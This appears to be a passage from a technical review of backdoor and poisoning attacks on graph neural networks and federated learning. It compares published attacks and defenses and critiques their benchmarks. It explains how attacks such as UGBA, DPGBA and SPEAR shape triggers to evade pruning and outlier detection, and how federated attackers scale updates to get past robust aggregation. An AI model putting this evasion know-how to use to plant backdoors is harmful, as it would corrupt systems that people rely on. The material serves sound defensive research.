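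The threshold for a successful attack also varies between speaker verification studies. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the similarity score is above 0.75, whatever threshold the verifier would use in practice. Fortier and colleagues use the scores of clean recordings to set the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The same trigger on the same model could therefore count as a success in one study but not in the other.

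## Graph neural networks

Poisoning one photograph or recording leaves the rest of the training set unchanged, but this is no longer true when the examples are connected. A graph consists of nodes, such as accounts on a social network, and edges between them, such as friendships. Each node usually has a list of features, such as the words in an account's profile. Graph neural networks classify whole graphs or single nodes by combining each node's features with those of its neighbors.

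### How a neighbor changes a prediction

This mixing is known as message passing. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey, write one layer of it as:

new h(v) = σ( W · φ( h(v), {h(u) : u is a neighbor of v} ) )

Here h(v) is the current feature vector of node v. The function φ combines it with the neighbors' vectors, for example by averaging them. W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After two layers, a node's vector depends on everything within two steps of it.

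Suppose each account has a single feature, φ averages the values of an account and its friends, and W and σ change nothing. The network labels an account "fake" if the result is below 0.5 and "genuine" otherwise. A fake account has the value 0.2 and three friends with values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The average of the four numbers is 0.2, so the network correctly labels the account "fake". The attacker now creates a new account with the value 3.2 and befriends the fake one. The average rises to 4.0 / 5 = 0.8, and the label changes to "genuine", although the fake account's own profile is unchanged.

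This trigger works only because its value is extreme. In a backdoor attack, the added node can look more ordinary because training on poisoned data has made the network respond strongly to a particular kind of neighbor.

A second layer spreads the effect further. If the friend with the value 0.3 has no other friends, its value after one layer is (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25, with or without the trigger. The second layer averages 0.25 with the fake account's new value, which gives 0.225 without the trigger and 0.525 with it. The trigger therefore also changes the label of this friend, who is a bystander, meaning a node that the attacker never touched.

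### Classifying whole graphs

When each example is a whole graph, the examples are separate, so the poison rate means the same as it does for images. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) used a random subgraph as the trigger. To insert a trigger with t nodes, they picked t of the graph's nodes at random and rewired the connections among them to match the trigger.

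By default, the trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset, and about 80% of the possible edges between those nodes. In the Twitter dataset, which is used to detect fake users, each graph shows one user and the accounts they follow or are followed by. These graphs have 63 nodes on average, so the trigger had 13 nodes and about 62 edges. By comparison, a 3-by-3 pixel patch covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training graphs, which is about 22 for Bitcoin transactions, 49 for Twitter and 166 for COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations.

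They also measured the percentage of graphs from other classes that were classified as the target class when part of the attack was missing.

| Where the attacker put the trigger | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40 | 19 | 25 |
| Training graphs only | 45 | 28 | 37 |
| Test graphs only | 51 | 24 | 52 |
| Both | 78 | 82 | 75 |

The last row shows that the three attacks have similar success rates, but the poison's contribution to those rates differs. On COLLAB, the success rate is 75%, but an unpoisoned network already assigned 52% of the triggered graphs to the target class, so the poison accounts for only 23 points. On Twitter, it accounts for 58 points. The effect of the trigger alone also has to be subtracted when judging MASTERKEY's synthetic voice in speaker verification.

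The network doesn't seem to memorize the trigger's exact connections. When Zhang and colleagues generated a new random subgraph of the same size and density for every Twitter graph, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time. The network may simply have learned to associate an unusually dense subgraph with the label "genuine". This would also explain why the success rate fell to 28% when they placed the trigger on nodes that were already densely connected.

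One defense tested comes with a mathematical guarantee. The defender makes many copies of a graph, keeps a random selection of the connections in each, and takes a majority vote over the predictions. A small trigger rarely survives in enough copies to change the result. On the Twitter dataset, this cut the success rate of the default 13-node trigger by 39 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2, but it did almost nothing against a trigger with 30% as many nodes as the average graph. The guarantee covered only triggers below 10%, or about six nodes, so the defense's success against the default trigger was measured but not guaranteed.

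### Triggers that have to be possible molecules

Many graph datasets describe molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. An attacker can add any subgraph to a molecule, but the result may be chemically invalid. For example, a neutral carbon atom normally forms four bonds, and chemistry software would reject a record that gave it a fifth. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* that many published evaluations omit this check and therefore count attacks that would never have reached the model.

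The ChemGuard check relies on molecular records containing a text string as well as a graph. A record passes if standard software can turn the string into a valid molecule and that molecule has the same atoms and bonds as the submitted graph. The second condition catches an attacker who edits the graph but not the string.

ChemGuard affects both the poison rate and the attack success rate. If an attacker alters 500 of 10,000 training molecules and 40% of the altered molecules pass ChemGuard, only 200 reach the model, and the real poison rate is about 2% instead of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues call the 40% the effective poisoning rate. At test time, they count a rejected molecule as a failed attack. If half of the triggered test molecules pass and the model assigns 90% of those to the target class, the attack success rate is 45%.

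Under these rules, attacks that edit only the graph lost much of their apparent success. But Nguyen and colleagues also built ChemBack, an attack whose poisoned molecules all follow them. It attaches a real chemical fragment by a single valid bond and favors fragments that make the molecule resemble clean molecules of the target class. ChemBack kept a high success rate and barely affected clean accuracy, without access to the victim's model. A validity check therefore corrects inflated results but doesn't stop attacks that use chemically valid molecules.

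### Measuring poison inside a single graph

In node classification, the training set is usually one large graph in which only some nodes have labels. The attacker picks some nodes as hosts, attaches a small trigger subgraph to each, and labels the hosts with the target class. Most recent studies follow the set-up in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which uses four datasets. Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv are citation networks whose nodes are scientific papers, and Flickr links image captions that share properties.

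The poison rate of a graph attack depends on whether one divides by all nodes or only by labeled ones. On OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues used 160 hosts in a graph of 169,343 nodes, or 0.09%. But only about a tenth of the nodes have training labels, so the hosts make up roughly 1% of the labeled examples. On Cora, ten hosts are 0.4% of the nodes and about 4% of the labeled ones. The rate among labeled nodes is more comparable to the poison rate of an image classifier, and by that measure these attacks poison a larger share of the data.

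Neither percentage includes the trigger. With three trigger nodes per host, the attacker adds 480 nodes to OGB-arxiv, and up to four edges per host if a single edge attaches each trigger. Researchers therefore usually state a budget as the number of hosts and the size of the trigger. SPEAR, a newer attack, changes some of the host's features without adding nodes or edges, so its budget must also include the number of features changed. In tests reported in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), SPEAR changed 5 of 128 features on OGB-arxiv and about 29 of 1,443 on Cora.

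Clean accuracy is harder to interpret on graphs because a backdoor can also affect the neighbors of poisoned nodes. Dai and colleagues warn that a false label on a node with many neighbors can harm predictions for those neighbors, so they mostly poison nodes with few. Averaging accuracy over all clean test nodes can hide this damage. OGB-arxiv has about 17,000 clean test nodes, so if a trigger caused errors on 100 neighbors, accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

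Studies differ on whether misclassifying a bystander node counts against the attack. GTA, one of the earliest graph attacks, aims to make the model assign the target class to every node within reach of the trigger, according to *Graph Neural Backdoor*. A misclassified neighbor therefore counts as a success for GTA, but it lowers clean accuracy in the protocol of Dai and colleagues.

Graph benchmarks must also choose between transductive and inductive tests, a choice that doesn't arise with photographs. In a transductive test, the test nodes are already in the training graph, without their labels, and the attacker can tune the trigger on the nodes it will later target. In an inductive test, they are absent during training. Dai and colleagues chose the inductive version. They removed 20% of the nodes, then attached triggers to half of these to measure attack success and used the other half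 to measure clean accuracy. This test is harder for an attacker and closer to a social network that keeps gaining users.

### From fixed subgraphs to disguised ones

Backdoor attacks that use a fixed subgraph as the trigger work poorly on large single graphs. Dai and colleagues compared one such attack, SBA-Gen, with GTA, which trains a second network, the generator, to design a different trigger for each host. They tested both on OGB-arxiv with three-node triggers. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

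| Number of hosts | 80 | 240 | 400 | 800 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Gen (fixed pattern) | 0.08 | 18.1 | 32.1 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GTA (designed for each host) | 37.4 | 62.4 | 72.4 | 82.7 | 94.8 |

As with undefended image classifiers, more poison makes attacks more successful. But GTA's triggers have a weakness specific to graphs, because connected nodes in real graphs tend to be similar (papers mostly cite papers on related subjects, for example), and GTA attaches nodes that are very different from their hosts. When Dai and colleagues removed the 10% of edges whose endpoints were least similar, GTA's success rate with 2,400 hosts fell from 94.8% to 1.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 64.5%.

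They then designed an attack that survives this pruning. UGBA adds a penalty to the generator's training for every trigger edge whose endpoints are less similar than a threshold T:

penalty = max(0, T − similarity)

With T at 0.8, an edge with a similarity of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.3, and an edge above 0.8 incurs no penalty. To choose its hosts, UGBA groups the nodes into clusters and favors nodes near a cluster's center, on the assumption that a trigger that works on typical nodes will work on most others. With 160 hosts on OGB-arxiv, averaged over three network designs, UGBA succeeded 96.6% of the time without a defense and 93.1% after pruning. GTA's figures were 75.0% and 0.01%.

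A trigger node can resemble its host and still not fit the overall distribution of the data. Outlier detection isolates such nodes. In tests by Pan and colleagues, it reduced UGBA's success rate to nearly zero on three datasets and to 23.5% on Pubmed. To evade outlier detection, the DPGBA attack trains its generator against a second network trained to tell trigger nodes from real ones, until the two kinds are hard to distinguish. DPGBA's success rates remained above 94% on all four datasets when outlier detection was applied.

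RIGBD, a later defense, removes edges at random and measures how much each node's prediction changes, regardless of what the trigger looks like. A host node's predicted label depends on the trigger, so cutting the edge between them should change the prediction abruptly, while an ordinary node has other neighbors that support its label. RIGBD then trains the model to be less confident in the suspicious labels. Pan and colleagues found that it kept the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA below 15% on every dataset. But SPEAR, which hides its trigger in the host's own features and so leaves no edge to cut, still succeeded between 62% and 100% of the time.

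Pan and colleagues also tried anti-backdoor learning, a defense from image classification. It stopped GTA and UGBA on Flickr but was unreliable elsewhere. On Cora and Pubmed, DPGBA and SPEAR both still succeeded more than 93% of the time. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, likewise consider image defenses hard to transfer to graphs, because message passing changes how both attacks and defenses behave.

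### Two defenses from May 2026

Pan and colleagues propose CoGBD, a defense meant to catch both kinds of trigger. It is based on what they call feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbors. A trigger should lower this similarity whether it sits in the neighborhood or in the node itself. On OGB-arxiv, it averaged 0.83 for clean nodes, 0.71 for UGBA's hosts, 0.53 for DPGBA's and 0.09 for SPEAR's.

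The gap is sometimes too small to identify hosts on its own. On Flickr, for example, SPEAR's hosts averaged 0.310 and clean nodes 0.320. CoGBD therefore trains a network to reconstruct each node's features and neighborhood, combines three kinds of reconstruction error, and flags the 3% of nodes with the highest total. On OGB-arxiv, with 565 hosts, it found at least 86% of them for every attack.

Flagging 3% of nodes also catches many clean ones. The training graph has about 137,000 nodes with the triggers added, so CoGBD flags about 4,100. The hosts and their triggers number at most 2,260, so at least 1,800 of the flagged nodes are clean. CoGBD limits the harm by weighting each node according to its error instead of treating all flagged nodes alike. Without these weights, clean accuracy in the GTA test fell from 65.1% to 60.5%. With them, no attack succeeded more than 7.3% of the time on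 any dataset, but none of the four attacks was designed to evade CoGBD.

Yang and colleagues start from what a trigger has to achieve. To change a host's label, it must outweigh the host's real neighbors. An attacker can do this with many weak trigger nodes or with a few strong ones, and their defense, PRAETORIAN, measures a symptom of each:

- Internal correlation: the defender hides a node's features and has a network guess them from the surrounding nodes. Trigger nodes follow a repeated pattern, so they are unusually easy to guess.
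- External influence: the defender hides a node's features and measures how much the predictions for its neighbors change. A strong trigger node changes them a lot.

Internal correlation and external influence each miss attacks that the other measure catches. On OGB-arxiv, GTA succeeded 96.0% of the time against a defense using only internal correlation and 0.01% of the time against one using only external influence. DPGBA succeeded 0.02% and 92.7% of the time, respectively. Using both measures reduced the average success rate over four attacks and four datasets to 0.55%, from 85.0% without a defense.

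CoGBD treats nodes as suspicious when they are hard to reconstruct, and PRAETORIAN when they are easy to reconstruct. These criteria don't necessarily conflict, because the reconstruction tasks differ. CoGBD checks for a mismatch between a node and its surroundings, while PRAETORIAN checks for a pattern that recurs across many triggers. A trigger can have both properties if it clashes with its surroundings in the same way every time.

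A backdoor can survive even after a defense finds and deletes most of the poisoned nodes. PRAETORIAN identified 95% of the hosts and 91% of the trigger nodes on average, but when Yang and colleagues only deleted these and retrained the model, attacks still succeeded 66% of the time. Both PRAETORIAN and CoGBD also train the model not to predict the target label for suspicious nodes. The main comparisons in both studies don't report robust accuracy, so it is unclear how many triggered nodes the defended models classify correctly.

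Yang and colleagues also attacked their own defense. The most effective evasion used a single trigger node per host and only hosts that already belonged to the target class, which left little for either measure to detect. Its success rate was at most 18.1%. Another approach added random noise to larger triggers. Its success rate passed 80% only with at least 80 hosts or very large triggers. Clean accuracy then fell by ten points or more, which a defender would probably notice.

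### Same datasets, different results

In the same month, Pan and colleagues tested several of the same attacks and defenses as Yang and colleagues. The two groups used different budgets for Cora, 40 hosts and 10. For OGB-arxiv, both used 565 hosts and three-node triggers and averaged over five runs, so their results should be close. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate in percent, first from Pan and colleagues and then from Yang and colleagues. GNNGuard is a general method for making graph networks more robust.

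| Defense on OGB-arxiv | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 / 93.7 | 99.1 / 99.0 | 96.8 / 92.3 |
| GNNGuard | 1.1 / 1.1 | 78.7 / 97.7 | 96.8 / 88.5 |
| Pruning dissimilar edges | 0.1 / 0.0 | 92.7 / 99.4 | 0.2 / 90.9 |
| Outlier detection | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.7 | 96.9 / 94.0 |
| RIGBD | 0.0 / 94.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 61.5 |
| The study's own defense | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.0 |

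Most of the cells agree reasonably well, but RIGBD either stops GTA completely or has no effect on it. The undefended success rates are almost identical, so the defense's settings are a more likely explanation than a stronger version of GTA. Those settings could also explain the difference in pruning against DPGBA, since pruning depends on a similarity threshold. RIGBD's 61.5% against DPGBA might be an average of runs in which it worked and runs in which it failed, as happened with Neural Cleanse on images.

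The two studies also report different clean accuracy against GTA after pruning and outlier detection, about 66% in one and below 39% in the other. Until someone reproduces both set-ups, it is uncertain how strong RIGBD is and how much either new defense improves on it.

### When the victim trains differently

All these attacks assume that the victim trains a graph network on labels from the start. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, Liu and Li (2025) looked at two alternatives. In contrastive learning, the victim first trains an encoder without labels by matching altered versions of the same graph. In prompt learning, the victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and adapts it by adding learned features or nodes to the input. On Pubmed, GTA succeeded 88.8% of the time against an ordinary supervised network, 31.5% against a contrastive one and 21.3%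 against a prompted one. Pubmed has three classes, so the last two figures are no better than random guessing.

Liu and Li's attack, CP-GBA, builds its triggers from real neighborhoods in the target class. It selects typical ones, refines them with prompt learning, and attaches the most similar trigger to each host node. They compared five attacks on 11 kinds of victim model: six supervised, two contrastive and three prompted. These are the average attack success rates on OGB-arxiv, in percent.

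| Defense | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 24 | 70 | 73 | 92 |
| Pruning dissimilar edges | 18 | 20 | 66 | 69 | 91 |
| Outlier detection | 16 | 19 | 55 | 66 | 91 |
| RIGBD | 15 | 17 | 42 | 60 | 91 |

CP-GBA was similarly successful on Cora, Pubmed and a Facebook dataset, with a success rate of at least 88% under every defense. RIGBD therefore fails against at least one attack that adds edges, as well as against SPEAR, which does not. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested CP-GBA, so it is unclear whether the newer defenses would stop it.

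There are two reasons to read these averages with care. Some of the victim models are poor classifiers even without an attack. A prompted network classified only 43.3% of clean Pubmed nodes correctly, compared with 84.9% for a supervised one, and it is less impressive to redirect a model that is already close to guessing. The triggers also come from the target class, so attaching one might change a host's predicted label through ordinary message passing, without any backdoor. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by testing an unpoisoned network on graphs with triggers added, but Liu and Li's main comparison has no such control.

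CP-GBA still depends on false labels. In the contrastive experiments, the victim trains the encoder without labels but then trains a classifier on the poisoned graph, where the attacker has mislabeled the hosts.

In federated training, several parties train one model without pooling their data, and the attacker's budget also includes the number of parties they control. Bkd-FedGNN (2023), a benchmark for graph networks trained this way, covers both graph and node classification. CBA and DBA, the earlier federated attacks that *Graph Neural Backdoor* lists, covered only graph classification.

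## Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model together without sharing their data. The clients may be phones training a model to predict their owners' next words, or hospitals that hold patient scans. A central server coordinates the training but has no access to their data, so it cannot search the data for triggers or false labels. An attacker who takes over a few clients controls both their data and their training, whereas a data poisoner controls only data. However, updates from the honest clients keep moving the shared model back toward normal behavior.

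### A training round

At the start of each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received. In the standard method, FedAvg, the server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

new weights = old weights + η × (sum of the K updates) / K

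K is the number of clients in the round, and η is the server learning rate, which sets how far the global model moves toward the average of the clients' models. At η = 1 it reaches that average, and at η = 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way. Some versions of FedAvg give more weight to clients with more data, which lets an attacker gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

Many defenses replace the average with a rule that a few clients should find harder to sway:

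- Median: for each weight separately, the server takes the middle value of all the updates.
- Trimmed mean: for each weight, the server drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
- Krum: the server scores each update by its distance from the others, keeps the one with the lowest score and discards the rest.
- Norm clipping: the server shrinks any update whose overall length exceeds a limit.
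- Robust learning rate: for each weight, the server counts how many updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If too few agree, it moves the weight in the opposite direction.

Krum's score for an update is the sum of its squared distances to the K − f − 2 updates nearest to it, where f is the number of attackers the server expects. An update with close neighbors gets a low score. The Multi-Krum variant averages several low-scoring updates.

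### Why honest clients look like outliers

Client data is non-IID when its distribution differs between clients. One phone's owner may photograph mostly cats and another's mostly trucks, so the two phones' updates will differ.

Suppose five clients take part in a round, one of them an attacker, and the model has only two weights. The first weight is used for the ordinary task. The second makes the model respond to the trigger, and the honest updates to it average zero. With K = 5 and f = 1, each Krum score is the sum of two squared distances.

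| Client | Update, similar data | Krum score | Update, non-IID data | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.4, −0.1) | 0.09 | (−4, −3) | 63 |
| B | (1.5, −0.1) | 0.06 | (−1, −1) | 26 |
| C | (1.6, 0.1) | 0.09 | (3, 1) | 25 |
| D | (1.8, 0.1) | 0.17 | (7, 3) | 57 |
| E (attacker) | (1.5, 2) | 7.32 | (1, 2) | 18 |

When the clients have similar data, the attacker's update is far from the others, so Krum rejects it and keeps client B's update. If their data differ, the honest updates spread out and the attacker's update falls among them. Its squared distances to C and B are 5 and 13, which add up to the lowest score, 18. Krum therefore keeps the malicious update and discards all four honest ones. Clients A and D are honest but look the most suspicious because their data are unusual.

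The other rules run into similar trouble. This is how far each would move the trigger weight, taking η as 1:

| Rule | Similar data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Krum | −0.10 | 2.00 |

With non-IID data, all three defenses do worse than plain averaging. The honest updates to the trigger weight cancel out in the average, but the trimmed mean drops the −3 and the 3 and keeps the attacker's 2. Norm clipping with a limit of 3 would shorten the updates of A, C and D and leave the attacker's unchanged.

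Suppose the robust learning rate requires four of the five clients to agree on whether to raise or lower a weight. If the clients have similar data, all five would raise the first weight, so the server raises it. Only three would raise the trigger weight, so the server lowers it, which works against the backdoor. If the data is non-IID, only three clients agree on each weight, so the server reverses both updates and the model gets worse at its ordinary task.

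*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) notes that robust aggregation rules usually assume clients' data is independent and identically distributed (IID), and that in some cases these rules make an attack more effective. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) describes CollaPois, an attack that exploits non-IID data. All the compromised clients receive the same backdoored model in advance and send updates that pull the shared model toward it, while honest clients' updates have no common target because their data differs.

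### BackFed's test conditions

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *BackFed*, a suite of 14 attacks and 17 defenses, to compare them under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, they simulated non-IID clients with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 100%. Usually, the experimenter draws shares for each class and divides its images among the clients accordingly. The smaller the distribution's alpha parameter, the more each class is concentrated in a few clients. Dao and colleagues set alpha to 0.5, but the earlier studies they list used values from 0.2 to 0.9, so two papers that both report "non-IID" results may have tested quite different conditions.

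Other datasets in the suite are already divided by user. FEMNIST contains 805,263 handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, and each writer is a client. This kind of split is closer to real use, but experimenters cannot adjust how uneven it is.

The attacker controls 10% of the clients and poisons 20 of the 64 examples in each of their training batches. For CIFAR-10, there are 100 clients, and the server picks ten per round. If all clients hold the same amount of data, about 3% of all examples carry the trigger, which is usually enough for a visible patch to succeed against a centrally trained classifier. But an average round includes only one of the attacker's clients, and about a third of rounds include none.

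Before the attack, Dao and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 clean rounds, after which its accuracy was 74.0%, about 20 points below that of the centrally trained network in *BackdoorBench*. The attack then lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without poison. They report three figures:

- Last-30 success: the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack.
- Peak success: the highest attack success rate in any round.
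- Lifespan: the number of rounds after the attack ends for which the success rate stays above 50%.

The image-classifier suites have no equivalent measure of a backdoor's lifespan, because training ends before testing begins. In federated learning, honest clients may keep training the model for months after the attacker leaves, and their updates dilute the backdoor.

The 50% threshold can be misleading, though. Edge-case attacks use rare but genuine inputs as triggers instead of a patch. On CIFAR-10 with FedAvg, the edge-case attack had a last-30 success of 46.6% and never rose above 50.5%, so its lifespan was zero however slowly it faded. Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors generally outlast fixed patches. The FEMNIST lifespans support this, at 198 rounds for the edge-case attack and 48 for the patch, but the CIFAR-10 lifespans, at 0 and 263, do not. In *Beyond Traditional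 Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose a separate measure of how much a backdoor weakens, called attack persistence.

### Errors in earlier experiments

Dao and colleagues read the published code of earlier attacks and found mistakes that affect the reported results:

- Most attacks add the trigger after the program has rescaled the image for the network. A real attacker can only change the original image.
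- The code for A3FL, an attack that optimizes its patch against the shared model, allows trigger values between −2 and 2. Dao and colleagues say that only values from 0 to 1 are possible. Once they corrected this, the attack became much less effective.
- The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, miscalculates a distance used by the DeepSight detector. The detector therefore looks worse than it is.
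- Neurotoxin, an attack designed to last, uses the same data to train the backdoor and to test it.

A 2026 version of *BackFed* reports that such bugs inflated the published results of several attacks. It adds that most attacks need so much computation that a server could defeat them by setting a time limit for updates.

Even without errors, earlier results are hard to compare. Some studies let attackers take part in a single round, some at fixed intervals and some in every round. Some also gave all the malicious clients the same dataset. Neurotoxin and another durable attack, Chameleon, worked better when the attackers shared their data. Dao and colleagues suggest that with separate datasets, the malicious updates point in different directions and spread over weights that honest clients also use, so later training erases the backdoor more easily.

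### One round or many

How the defenses rank depends heavily on how the attackers take part. In BackFed's main test, malicious clients poison the model whenever the server selects them. In the single-round test, they take part only once and multiply their updates so that averaging does not dilute them. With ten clients and η = 1, for example, a lone attacker would multiply its update by ten. The table gives results for a fixed patch on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages except lifespan, which is in rounds.

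| Rule | Many rounds: last-30 success | Many rounds: peak | Many rounds: lifespan | Single round: last-30 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 | 99.4 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 6 | 49.8 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 95.9 | 70 | 23.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 0 | 75.8 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 99.6 | 30 | 100.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 100.0 | 97 | 0.0 |
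| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 59.4 | 127 | 0.0 |

RFA combines updates using the geometric median, which treats each update as a whole. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, on the assumption that attackers act alike.

Krum is the best defense in the first test and one of the worst in the second, while the trimmed mean goes from 82.6% to 0.8%. An enlarged update has extreme values, which the trimmed mean drops and norm clipping shrinks. An attacker who returns many times can send modest updates that get past both rules. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure to the enlarged updates being close to each other, though far from the honest ones. This explanation requires several attackers in the same round, because a single enlarged update would get the worst score.

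The reversal does not hold for the fixed patch on FEMNIST, where Krum kept the attack's success rate below 1% in both tests. But the edge-case attack on FEMNIST succeeded 96.5% of the time with Krum and 91.6% with no defense, so Krum does not deserve the label "reliable", which Dao and colleagues give it for attacks over many rounds.

The robust learning rate shows why a single figure is not enough to judge a defense. Its last-30 success was only 11.3%, but success peaked at 100% and the lifespan was 97 rounds. The backdoor must have appeared and then disappeared, or returned after the attackers left.

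Some low attack success rates also come from damaged models. Dao and colleagues trained FEMNIST models from scratch under each aggregation rule with no attack. Accuracy was 74.8% with FedAvg, 73.3% with norm clipping and 68.2% with Krum, but only 54.1% with the median, 27.9% with the robust learning rate and 10.2% with FoolsGold. On the same dataset, the robust learning rate limited the fixed patch's success rate to 0.2%. The attack tests started from a pretrained model, so accuracy there may have been higher, but the robust learning rate would be of little use to a server that needs to train a new model.

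### Defenses that do worse than averaging

On CIFAR-10, the fixed patch succeeded more often under the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold than under FedAvg, which has no defense. Non-IID data could explain this, as in the example with five clients, but so could a difference in the server learning rate.

Dao and colleagues tested the effect of η on FedAvg separately. With a higher η, the fixed-patch backdoor developed faster, reached a higher success rate and faded sooner after the attack stopped. With η = 0.1, the backdoor developed slowly and lasted longer. They recommend an η between 0.4 and 0.6.

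The main results resemble that pattern. Under FedAvg and norm clipping, attack success was moderate and lasted 263 and 127 rounds, respectively. Under the trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold, it exceeded 80% but fell below half within 70 rounds. Dao and colleagues set η to 0.1 in the defenses "that involve a server learning rate", so the other defenses may have moved the model ten times as far in each round. This can't be confirmed from the appendix, which refers to the project's code for each method's settings.

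The FEMNIST results fit this explanation less well. Attacks again succeeded far more often under RFA (99.4%) and FoolsGold (98.3%) than under FedAvg (65.2%), but here the backdoors also lasted longer, at 156 and 130 rounds compared with 48. Both causes may contribute. Running every rule with the same η would separate their effects. Until someone does that, the table is weak evidence that these defenses help an attacker.

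### Distributed triggers

In a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on only one piece of the trigger, and the attacker stamps the whole pattern on inputs at test time. The original DBA study found this more effective than giving every malicious client the full trigger. Dao and colleagues found the opposite when both triggers had the same total number of pixels. Under FedAvg, the distributed trigger's success rate was 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for the fixed patch.

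Dao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the server picks clients. In the original study, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, so the model learned the pieces of the trigger together. When the server randomly selects ten of 100 clients, only about a quarter of rounds include two or more attackers. When Dao and colleagues restored conditions like the original ones, the distributed attack became stronger and lasted longer. Both findings can therefore be correct, but an attacker normally cannot choose when the server selects its clients.

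### Success without poison

The attacks A3FL and IBA use the current shared model to design their triggers. A3FL optimizes a small patch, while IBA trains a second network to generate a faint change for each image. Both triggers are close to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes that fool an untampered model. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise notes that durable attacks, including these two, largely rely on fixed patterns or adversarial perturbation.

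Dao and colleagues observed that optimized triggers of this kind succeeded up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning. IBA later reached 100%. If its trigger also started at 60%, poisoning can account for at most 40 points, and possibly fewer, because the attackers keep improving the trigger during training. Results for MASTERKEY's synthetic voice and for dense subgraphs needed the same correction. Testing the final trigger on a model trained for the same number of rounds without poison would give the right baseline.

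This would explain why detecting the attackers did so little to stop IBA. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum discarded 81.8% of IBA's malicious updates (recall), and 81.8% of the updates it discarded were malicious (precision). The attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The malicious clients send about 300 updates over 300 rounds, so roughly 55 got through. These may have been enough to plant a backdoor, but a trigger that already works on a clean model also depends less on malicious updates.

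Precision and recall are identical here because Dao and colleagues gave the server the number of attackers in each round, and it discarded exactly that many updates. For every attacker it missed, it therefore discarded one honest client's update. This setup also guarantees that Multi-Krum raises no false alarms in rounds without attackers, since it discards nothing in them. A real server would have to estimate the number of attackers.

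Another detector, BackdoorIndicator, had a recall of 99.3% against IBA, and again the attack succeeded every time. Its precision was only 13.5%. In CIFAR-10 rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the clients are malicious on average, so a detector that flagged every client would have 100% recall and about 15% precision. BackdoorIndicator evidently flagged nearly every client. If the server really discarded nearly all the updates, the poisoned ones can hardly explain IBA's perfect success rate.

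Dao and colleagues write that the optimized attacks push precision and recall down to near-random levels for every detector, but Multi-Krum's figures on CIFAR-10 contradict this. The detectors did fail to prevent the attacks, though Multi-Krum failed because of what remained after detection. A third detector, FLDetector, also had odd scores, with exactly 40.0% precision and 20.0% recall against all five attacks. Flagging the same five clients each time, two of them malicious, would produce those figures.

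IBA kept its advantage on FEMNIST's grayscale images, reaching 97.6% under FedAvg, while A3FL fell from 96.9% on CIFAR-10 to 60.1% on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues say that both attacks are less effective on small grayscale images, but their figures show this clearly only for A3FL.

Fixed-phrase text triggers do not have this complication. In BackFed's next-word test on Reddit comments, the phrase "pasta from Astoria tastes" makes the model predict "delicious". The attackers enlarged their updates and poisoned all of their own examples, and their success rate stayed above 95% throughout the attack and for 200 rounds afterwards. Attacks on a sentiment classifier had similar results. No defense was in place, so these tests measure how strong an attack can be without one.

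### How much non-IID data changes the results

Dao and colleagues list robustness to different degrees of heterogeneity among their test criteria, but the 2025 version contains no results that vary alpha. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu et al.) does vary data distribution, as one of 13 factors, but for graph networks. Dao and colleagues consider FLPoison, which tests both backdoors and other kinds of poisoning, the benchmark most comparable to BackFed. They compare the two directly only on speed, and BackFed ran more than seven times faster with 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10.

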